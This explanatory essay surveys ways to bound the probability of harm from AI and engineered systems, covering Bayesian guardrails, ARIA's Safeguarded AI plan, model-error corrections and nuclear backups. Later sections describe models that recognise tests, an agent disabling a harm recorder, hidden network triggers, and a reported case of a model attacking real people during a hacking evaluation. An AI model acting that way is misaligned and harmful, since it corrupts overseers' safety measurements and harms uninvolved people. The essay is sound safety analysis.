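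Bounding the probability of harm is fairly easy when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The true theory eventually has a higher posterior than any other. The guardrail can then multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, pick the theory with the largest product, and use its probability of harm as the bound. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its posterior is no larger, so its probability of harm must be at least as large.

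However, the theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes. An agent's observations also depend on its earlier actions, so they are rarely independent draws.

### Why the true theory rarely falls far

The more general result allows observations to depend on each other, and relies on how the posterior probability of the true theory changes as observations arrive. Suppose two theories about a drone's landing sensor, that it fails on 10% of flights or on 50%, start with even odds, and that 10% is right. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory, so W starts at 2.

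- If the sensor fails on the next flight, the posterior on the true theory drops to 1/6, and W rises to 6.
- If the sensor works, the posterior rises to 9/14, and W falls to 14/9.

The sensor really fails 10% of the time, so the expected value of W after the flight is

0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 14/9 = 2,

which is where it started. Bengio and colleagues prove that W never increases on average when the true theory generates the data, whatever the rival theories are. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale.

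The paper compares W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from by holding. Suppose an investor buys at the starting price and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 20 times that. The probability of this happening can't be above 1 in 20, or the plan would make money on average. The general statement is Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939:

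P(W ever reaches W₀/δ) ≤ δ,

where W₀ is the starting value. Since W is 1 divided by the posterior, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior on the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

In general, this bound cannot be improved. For example, the first observation might be certain under a rival theory but have a probability of only 5% under the true theory, with the two agreeing about everything afterwards. That observation occurs in 5% of cases. When it does, if the true theory had a small prior, its posterior drops to about a twentieth of the prior and stays there, because no later data can distinguish the two theories.

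The rule for discarding theories follows from this. Rank the theories by posterior probability, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The combined posterior is never more than 1, so a theory whose posterior is at least α always stays. Proposition 4.5 in the paper then states that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

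then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every possible action,

P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, theory) among the theories kept.

With ten equally likely theories and δ at 5%, α has to be below 0.005. After 10,000 flights without a failure, the theory that the drone fails 5 times in 10,000 has a posterior of 1.2% and stays on the list. The theory with 6 in 10,000 has 0.4% and is dropped, as are those with higher rates, which gives the figure of 5 in 10,000.

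### A confidence level inside a Bayesian method

The method needs a prior and a posterior, but δ is a frequentist probability. Like Neyman's confidence level, it is defined over the data that the true theory could produce. It is an upper bound on how often those data would lead the developer to discard the true theory.

The developer's own beliefs give a different number. After the 10,000 clean flights, the posterior probability that the failure rate is above 5 in 10,000 is 0.7%. The guarantee allows for an error rate of 5%, and it would hold for a regulator who rejects the developer's prior as a description of anybody's beliefs, because the prior serves only as a set of weights. (The regulator would still have to accept the list of theories.)

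The bound also holds at all times simultaneously, so it remains valid even if testers stop when the record looks good, which can invalidate an ordinary confidence bound. This is partly why the figure is 5 in 10,000 rather than the 3 in 10,000 given by the rule of three.

The bound weakens as the number of theories grows. With 1,024 theories that have equal priors and δ at 5%, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so the guardrail has to account for any theory with a posterior of even 1 in 20,000. If the priors are unequal, the condition on α depends on the prior of the true theory. Since nobody knows which theory is true, the developer has to assume a minimum for that prior.

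### The true theory has to be on the list

The proposition assumes realizability, which means that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior probability above zero. If the drone fails 20 times in 10,000, a list of theories whose highest failure rate is 10 in 10,000 can't give a correct bound.

The posterior may not even converge. In one of the paper's examples, a coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior probability are that it favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. Suppose the favoured side comes up 60% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, a fair coin has typically produced about 30 more of one side than of the other, which makes one false theory about 200,000 times as probable as its rival. With more tosses, the rival becomes the more probable theory, and the two keep alternating forever.

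A developer can easily list every possible failure rate to a reasonable precision, but it is much harder to write a list of theories that includes one that is right about everything an AI agent might encounter. Bengio and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong before they take a risk.

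The paper also discusses a pair of theories that no amount of ordinary data can separate. In one, the harm variable represents whether harm has occurred, and in the other it represents whether somebody has recorded harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the recording works. An agent that learned to avoid only recorded harm might then disable the recorder. With α close enough to zero, both theories very probably stay on the list, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, provided the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful. A guardrail that averaged over the theories would give that theory's prediction of harm only as much weight as its posterior probability.

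### Ten slot machines that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten slot machines. Each machine has a random subset of ten features, which the agent can see. A machine's average payout is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and individual payouts vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally likely.

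If a payout is above a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The threshold is the average payout expected from the best of the ten machines, about 4.1. The best machines are therefore the most dangerous, much as profit can conflict with safety. A game lasts at most 25 plays. The agent favours machines it expects to pay well, and the guardrail blocks any machine whose estimated probability of exploding is above a limit. If it blocks all ten, the game ends.

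The paper compares several guardrails over 10,000 games at different limits.

| How the guardrail estimates the risk | Explosions | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the true theory (a cheat, for comparison) | Almost none at strict limits, many at a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over the posterior | None at strict limits, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower than with the cheat |
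| Worst theory kept, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost everything |
| Worst theory kept, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early explosions cut too many games short |
| Theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | Few | Low |

Explosions still happened at the 10% limit even with perfect knowledge of the risks, because the limit applies to each play separately. An agent that took a 10% risk 25 times would blow itself up in 93% of games.

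The overcaution is easiest to see before the first play, when the agent doesn't know which features pay. With α low enough for a 95% guarantee, the guardrail still considers all 1,024 theories, so it treats each machine as if all its features paid. At a limit of 10% it blocks any machine with three or more features, since a machine with an average payout of 3 explodes 13% of the time. The typical machine has five features, and in 57% of games all ten machines have at least three, so the agent never gets to play. The averaging guardrail allows machines with up to four features and blocks all ten in only about 1% of games.

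A higher α gives the agent more freedom but weakens the guarantee. The proposition guarantees a correct bound in at least a fraction 1 − 1,024α of cases. This fraction is negative once α is above 0.001, so the guarantee no longer applies. In a separate run without a guardrail, the bounds for larger α were correct far more often than guaranteed, but this good overall record came from the less dangerous plays. For plays with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the estimate was usually too low.

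At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. So in this game the guarantee applied only at settings that let the agent do very little. One toy experiment can't show that this will always happen, and an agent that starts with more data would face a shorter list. But the paper gives no limit on how much the bound can exaggerate a risk, and lists this as an open problem.

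All these calculations were exact, which is possible with 1,024 theories. For realistic problems, a neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and finding the worst plausible theory is harder still. Bengio writes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the approximation can improve with more computing power alone. He finds this encouraging because in most catastrophic scenarios, more powerful AI makes matters worse. He also asks how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit errors in the network that checks them.

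### A probability over what training might produce

A network trained to estimate risks could itself be dangerous if training gave it goals of its own and it understated risks to achieve them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a suitable training method would make this very unlikely. The nonprofit LawZero is developing the system the paper describes, a "Scientist AI" whose central component is a predictor that answers questions with probabilities.

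The predictor is trained to match the ideal Bayesian posterior given a fixed set of data. Before training, the developers convert most texts into records of who claimed what, so that the predictor has to explain people's claims rather than imitate them. Training must never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Formally, training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a swap between futures that are interchangeable under the prior, such as heads and tails in next year's coin toss. Training therefore can't favour a predictor for making heads happen.

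A guardrail then withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm too much compared with staying silent. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Doubling a small probability adds about 0.7.) The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, would raise the log-odds of the harm over the whole deployment by more than a limit the designers have set. Theorem 5.26 then gives

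P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors are grouped into bands by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. Training can multiply the dangerous share within a band by at most C. After training, that share is therefore at most C × R in every band, and so at most C × R overall. If R were 1 in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in a million.

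The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on the arguments that C and R are small. The argument for a small C is that no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. The paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to gradually harm 100 healthy users, with 100 critical messages to each, the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^-20000.

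Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only to convey the scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, a single flaw, such as a failure to detect slow manipulation, could cause all 10,000 misjudgements together. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, R would be at least 1%. There is reason to take this possibility seriously, because Knight and Leveson's 27 program versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

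The paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling random networks also helps little, because hardly any of them score as well as a trained one, and the share of dangerous predictors among those few matters most.

The probability in this theorem is over the predictors that training might produce. The finished predictor is either dangerous or not, like the drone controller that may have a shared defect.

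The ideal posterior also determines what counts as harm. If nothing in the data suggests that a certain chemical is poisonous, a predictor whose answers lead people to produce it can count as safe. The paper leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. The paper also has to assume that the ideal posterior, used with the guardrail, would stay within the limit for the whole deployment. A limit on each answer doesn't ensure this. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the odds would be about 22,000 times higher.

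LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. It presents this result as a formal case that is "not an absolute guarantee". The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, hostile inputs, agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors interacting.

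The 2024 bound limits harm in the actual world but assumes a perfectly computed posterior. The 2026 bound allows for imperfect training, but it measures harm by the posterior. A developer would need something like both to promise that a trained predictor will rarely cause actual harm.

### A limit for every plausible starting condition

The British research agency ARIA has funded work on guarantees of a stricter form. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for ARIA's programme of that name, asks for a limit that holds for each starting condition separately:

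P(unsafe outcome | starting condition C) ≤ p, for every C in the set I.

The set I contains every plausible starting condition for the system, possibly infinitely many. For the drone, it could include every wind speed up to 15 metres per second and every battery level above 20%. An average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still allow a rate of 1 in 100 in one condition in a hundred, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 in every condition rules this out. Testing can't establish such a limit for infinitely many conditions, so Dalrymple wants AI systems to search for proofs that a simple, trusted program can check.

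Because the specification covers every condition in I, the worst one determines the result. A drone that performs very well except in one rare combination of wind and low battery fails the specification, unless the developer improves the drone or removes that combination from I. Removing it is legitimate if the drone really stays on the ground under those conditions. But it is also an easy way to make a bad drone pass, so Dalrymple wants people to audit the models that define the conditions.

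The plan's example of a specification has a limit of 1 in 10,000:

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control who would not have been harmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

The comparison with doing nothing keeps the developer from being blamed for accidents that would have happened anyway. It also means that the lives a system saves do not offset the deaths it causes. A drone that carries defibrillators could save dozens of people and still fail the specification because a falling parcel might kill somebody.

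The comparison works less well if doing nothing is dangerous. If a power grid would collapse without a controller, a bad AI controller might cause the same blackout, and the people it harmed wouldn't count because they would have been harmed anyway. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail has a similar limitation, because it treats doing nothing as the cautious choice. For a grid, a better baseline would be the controller that the AI system replaces. With either baseline, nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system, so this probability has to come from a world model even after the system has been in service for years.

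### Ranges in place of single probabilities

Dalrymple also wants to combine probabilities with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has good grounds for any particular probability. He argues that some spaces of possibilities have no probability distribution, or even a natural way to spread probability evenly. The drone's failure rate is a mild example, because two ways of spreading belief over it both look neutral but give different results. Spreading belief evenly over rates from 0 to 1 puts 0.9% of it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, while spreading it evenly over the powers of ten from one in a million to 1 puts 17% there.

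One response is to keep a set of distributions, called a credal set. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a learner that starts from many priors, updates each on the data, and produces a range of predictions. They name this learner after the philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended decisions based on sets of probabilities. The main motivation for using many priors is the objection that a single "uninformative" prior misrepresents ignorance.

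A standard version, the imprecise Dirichlet model, gives simple results for the drone. It includes every prior of a certain family that carries as much weight as s flights. After k crashes in n flights, the probability of a crash on the next flight lies between

k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s).

With s set to 1, the range before any flights runs from 0 to 1, which reflects knowing nothing. After 10,000 clean flights it runs from 0 to 1 in 10,000, and after one crash in 10,000 flights it runs from 1 to 2 in 10,000. A cautious regulator would compare the upper end with the limit. Somebody still has to choose s, and at s = 2 the upper end after 10,000 clean flights doubles to 2 in 10,000. Allowing every possible prior wouldn't avoid that choice usefully, because the set would include priors so strong that no record could shift them, and the range would never become useful. Conservative Bayesian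 inference also works with a set of priors, but restricts it to those that fit beliefs the assessor is prepared to defend.

When uncertainty is represented by a set of distributions, new evidence can widen the range of probabilities for an event, an effect called dilation that Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied in 1993. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, and reports only that the two results match. Before the report, the probability that the fair coin landed heads was 50%. After it, the probability equals the second coin's unknown chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. A guardrail that uses the upper end of the range could therefore allow an action and then block it after receiving more information, whatever that information was. A Bayesian with an even prior for the second coin would have stayed at 50%.

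### From gatekeepers to tools for proof

ARIA originally planned for AI systems to help build the models, find the proofs and train a system that could pass them. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade the world to use powerful AI only behind such a "gatekeeper". In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency announced that it would rather extend the programme's mathematical tools than invest in specialised AI systems, because frontier AI had advanced so fast.

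In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann reports that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools that let AI agents write and check formal proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and aims instead to make society more resilient.

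The new plan keeps most of the mathematical ambitions. It still mentions upper limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and still calls for a framework for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. But the first applications are in cybersecurity, where a proof about a program's code often needs no model of wind or human behaviour. In an earlier American project, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. Ammann lists models with imprecise probabilities among the areas to work towards as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

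## What happens to the number if the model behind it is wrong

Even when the calculation is correct, a guardrail's bound on harm fails if the true theory is missing from its list, and a proof about a drone fails if the equations leave out ice. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) ask how much the possibility of such errors in the model should change a very small probability estimate. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, they have calculated its probability given that their argument is sound.

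Let X be the catastrophe and S the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | S) P(S) + P(X | not S) P(not S).

Suppose the experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if it were. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens is just under 1 in a billion. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1 in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the experts' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

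Lowering the calculated risk further barely reduces the total risk at this point. If engineers cut the calculated risk to 1 in a trillion, the total falls by only 0.1%, whereas halving the probability of a flaw halves the total. The correction is negligible for ordinary risks. With a calculated risk of 1 in 100 and the same doubts, it changes the total by less than 0.1%.

Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw could also mean the risk is lower than the experts think, but when the calculated figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. They don't think their argument gives us a reason to avoid dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping it will destroy the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two fears cancel out. They also don't think all tiny probabilities are suspect, because people who run lotteries calculate them reliably.

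The formula also applies to the paper's own argument. Someone who is 90% sure that the paper is wrong and that experts' figures should be taken at face value still gets a probability of about 1 in 10 million in the example, a hundred times the experts' figure.

### Three places for a flaw

To estimate the probability that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues split it into the theory (T), the model (M) and the calculation (C):

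P(S) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

For the drone, the theory is mechanics and aerodynamics, the model is a particular set of equations with a particular distribution of gusts, and the calculation is what the verifier computes from them. Serious work has gone wrong in each of these three parts. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of the day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

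A machine-checked proof improves only the reliability of the calculation. If the theory is adequate with probability 99.9%, the model with probability 99% and the calculation with probability 99.9%, the argument has a 1.2% probability of being flawed. A perfect calculation would lower this to 1.1%.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 for a flaw comes partly from retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model gave an estimated rate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit, because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong in 1 to 2% of cases. A safety report on a reactor probably gets more checking than a typical biology paper, so these rates are a rough guide at best.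 But reducing the chance of a flaw from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion would take an enormous amount of extra checking.

### The risk that a collider destroys the Earth

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up, physicists considered whether it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe, and the stars have survived. From this, physicists calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The calculation takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk the physicists calculated.

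RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument that it was safe. Nobody lives to observe the destruction of their own planet, so we would find the Earth intact even if such disasters were common and we had been lucky. They corrected for this and arrived at a risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound, so the collider was apparently safe despite the flaw.

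That case suggests that P(X | not S) can be very small, but not how small. Estimating it means supposing that the argument is wrong in a way no expert has noticed, then judging how likely the disaster would be. There are no past disasters of this kind to base the estimate on. Ord and colleagues therefore start from the risk that people might accept and calculate how small P(X | not S) would have to be. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, in a world of 6.5 billion people. The second term then has to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the probability of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and wanted more analysis than the existing safety report offered.

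A physicist could reply that 0.15% is too high, because most undetected flaws are small gaps in arguments whose conclusions are still true. This is plausible, but it is a judgement without data, and the whole answer depends on it.

A regulator who won't make that judgement can assume that harm occurs whenever the assessment is flawed, which gives an upper bound on the risk instead of an estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had assessed the LHC spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and argues that the upper bound is mostly the chance that the assessment is flawed. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the upper bound is also about 1 in 10,000.

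A second argument can lower the upper bound on the risk if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. The LHC's safety analysis has three arguments about microscopic black holes. They should evaporate immediately. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have left many of them inside the Earth without destroying it. If they last and lose their charge, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it has left, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 probability of failing, the probability of all three failing would be 1 in a million. But they all depend on current physics, so the true figure is probably higher.

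### NASA's two numbers for the Space Shuttle

Rockets, unlike colliders, have a record of failures. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

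Shuttles flew another 110 missions before they retired in 2011, and one of these, Columbia's in 2003, ended with the loss of the crew. At a rate of 1 in 100, the probability of at least one loss in 110 flights is 67%. At 1 in 100,000 it is 0.1%. (Including Challenger makes the managers look worse still, with two losses in 135 flights, but the engineers may have had that accident in mind when they gave their estimates.)

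The managers had set aside the most relevant evidence. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two such rockets, so even with special care the chance of a rocket failure was about 1 in 50 per flight. NASA officials objected that the rockets in the count carried no crew, and that with a crew aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

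The rocket record can supply the missing term in the formula. Suppose a manager had been 90% sure of the argument for 1 in 100,000, and had used the record's failure rate of 1 in 50 for the case where the argument was wrong. The manager's overall estimate would have been about 1 in 500, which is 200 times the official figure.

Feynman estimated the risk from unknown flaws in the main engines in a similar way, by counting past surprises. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the risk is 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The manufacturer's engineers put the total probability of engine failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in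 300, and its management at 1 in 100,000.

Near misses had even made officials more confident. The designers had not meant the rubber rings that sealed the boosters to erode at all, but on an earlier flight hot gas had eroded one to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to claiming the same safety factor for a new bridge after a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. NASA predicted erosion with a curve fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice what the curve predicted.

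People remember the shuttle because it failed, so this case can't reveal how often official figures are a thousand times too low.

### A backup that may be perfect

Engineers can sometimes design a system so that a flawed argument does limited damage. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The system has two parts, and either can shut the reactor down. The main part runs about 100,000 lines of software, too much code for anyone to call faultless, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that engineers might plausibly claim its design has no faults.

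Multiplying the two parts' failure rates would be a mistake. Some situations are harder to handle than others, so when one part fails, the other is more likely to fail as well. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by using a different number for the backup, the probability that it is imperfect. Let p be the main part's failure rate and q the probability that the backup has any fault that could ever make it fail. A perfect backup never fails, so

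P(both fail) ≤ P(main part fails and backup is imperfect) = p × q.

Whether the backup is perfect is fixed by its design. For someone who already knows p, the probability that the main part fails in an emergency, learning that the backup is imperfect therefore doesn't change how likely the main part is to fail next time. This means p can be multiplied by q, the probability that the backup is imperfect, to get an upper bound on the probability that both fail. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect backup fails every time the main part does. If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, the probability that both fail in the next emergency is at most 1 in 100,000.

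The chance p is taken over a long series of imagined emergencies, and q over all the backups that the same engineers might have designed for the same problem. The assessors don't know either value, so they have to average p × q over their beliefs, which can reintroduce a dependence between the two. Suppose they think the engineers are equally likely to have been careful or careless. If the engineers were careful, p is 1 in 10,000 and q is 1 in 1,000. If they were careless, p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 10. The average of p × q is 5 in 100,000. Averaging p and q separately and then multiplying gives 2.8 in 100,000, which is too low because carelessness would affect both parts. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" backup in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

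This design puts an upper bound on the term that Ord and colleagues found hard to estimate. If the argument for the backup's perfection is wrong, the reactor is still no worse off than with the main part alone, which engineers can test. Similarly, a drone flown by a neural network could have a simple circuit that opens a parachute whenever the drone falls too fast. If the network fails on 3 flights in 10,000 and the circuit has a 1% probability of being imperfect, the drone falls without a parachute on at most 3 flights in a million.

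This leaves out worn parts and parachutes that open when they shouldn't. The circuit also must not share a weak point with the network. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for filtering sensor readings. That software had no independent backup, although other parts of the aircraft's control system did.

### Attackers and systems that recognise tests

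The value of p comes from tests. If the weather is windier in service than it was in the tests, a developer can correct p for the difference, but learned systems also face two problems that this correction doesn't solve.

A failure rate measured on random inputs can be misleading when an attacker chooses the inputs. If one in a billion possible messages makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions, a million random tests will miss the problem 99.9% of the time. An attacker who finds such a message can send it every day and share it, so the failure rate in service can be close to 100% for anyone who knows it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. In the extreme case, someone could plant a trigger in a network and make the trigger cryptographically hard to detect for anyone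 who doesn't already know it. For a system under attack, a failure rate means little without an estimate of the effort needed to find a failure.

A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to do this, and their exhaust was much cleaner in the laboratory than on the road. A language model can do it without anyone having programmed it to. Suppose a model never causes harm when it thinks it is being tested, and causes harm with probability h when it thinks a task is real. If it recognises a share r of tests, and mistakes a share s of real tasks for tests, then

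failure rate in tests = (1 − r) h

failure rate in service = (1 − s) h.

If r is 96% and s is zero, the model fails 25 times as often in service as in tests. Ten thousand clean test runs then count as only 400, and the 95% bound on the failure rate in service rises from 3 in 10,000 to 75 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs provides a bound.

Real models do consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That 96% isn't the r in the formula, because a model can consider the possibility, reject it, and act as it would have anyway. Correcting the bound would require knowing how much the suspicion changes what the model does.

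Anthropic has published an analysis in which an AI investigator examined the model's internal states in audit transcripts and an AI judge scored the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. It criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

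The direction of the error is not obvious. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated reruns of the situation, in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that takes more liberties when it thinks nothing is real could behave worse in tests than in service. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

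### Whether a world model can be good enough

Dalrymple and colleagues favor relying on a world model partly because a system might detect when it is being tested. A proof that no command from the controller can crash the drone holds whether or not the controller detects a test. But the proof needs an accurate world model, and critics doubt that anyone can build one for the cases that matter most.

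Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check covered faults in the program but not the parachute, the atmosphere or the computer's transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

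Biology is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk from a given DNA sequence is below a set limit. Dickson points out that in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Someone would also have to measure the body's starting state and check that the actual DNA synthesiser matches the one in the proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares what such proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

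Some of this criticism targets a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Dickson writes that advocates hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%, but Martinez Suñe replies that the approach doesn't rely on this, because the specification can itself contain a probability of harm. A commenter on Dickson's essay adds that proving a synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens wouldn't require simulating the human body. That guarantee is much narrower and doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list.

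Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is correct at 20 degrees and at 49, and nobody needs to know the starting temperature precisely. Ammann calls this kind of model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events and switch control to a cautious backup when they diverge. A commenter on Ammann's piece supports monitoring but objects that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, and calls it "risible" to claim that overapproximations can be both sound and useful.

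A wind model that allows gusts of up to 100 metres per second is almost certainly sound, but no small drone could pass a test against it. If the limit is 10 metres per second, the drone passes easily, but the model is wrong on many afternoons. The approach works if some limit in between is both rarely exceeded and possible to fly in, and for wind there probably is one. For a computer program written by an AI system, the model would have to distinguish safe code from code with a hidden weakness. If a cautious model couldn't do so, nearly all code would fail the test.

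Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general reason for optimism. They argue that an AI system is most dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't seem enough to justify optimism about a guarantee, because no human might be able to read or check the system's model. The system might also succeed by adjusting its plan as it goes, and it needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan.

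They also reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, and their formula (1 − ε)ⁿ is a simple example. It is a special case of Ord and colleagues' formula, in which the risk is zero while the model is right and 100% once it is wrong. Assuming 100% is cautious, since most errors in a wind model don't bring a drone down, and it avoids having to estimate the risk given a flaw. But someone still has to supply ε. If the wind and the drone's motion stayed within the model's limits on all 10,000 test flights, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the share of flights that go outside those limits. The developer had already obtained the same figure by counting crashes, without a model.

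The model is still useful, because the developer can retrain the network and prove the new version safe without another 10,000 flights, as long as it flies in the same conditions. The developer can also check the model against other evidence, such as decades of wind measurements.

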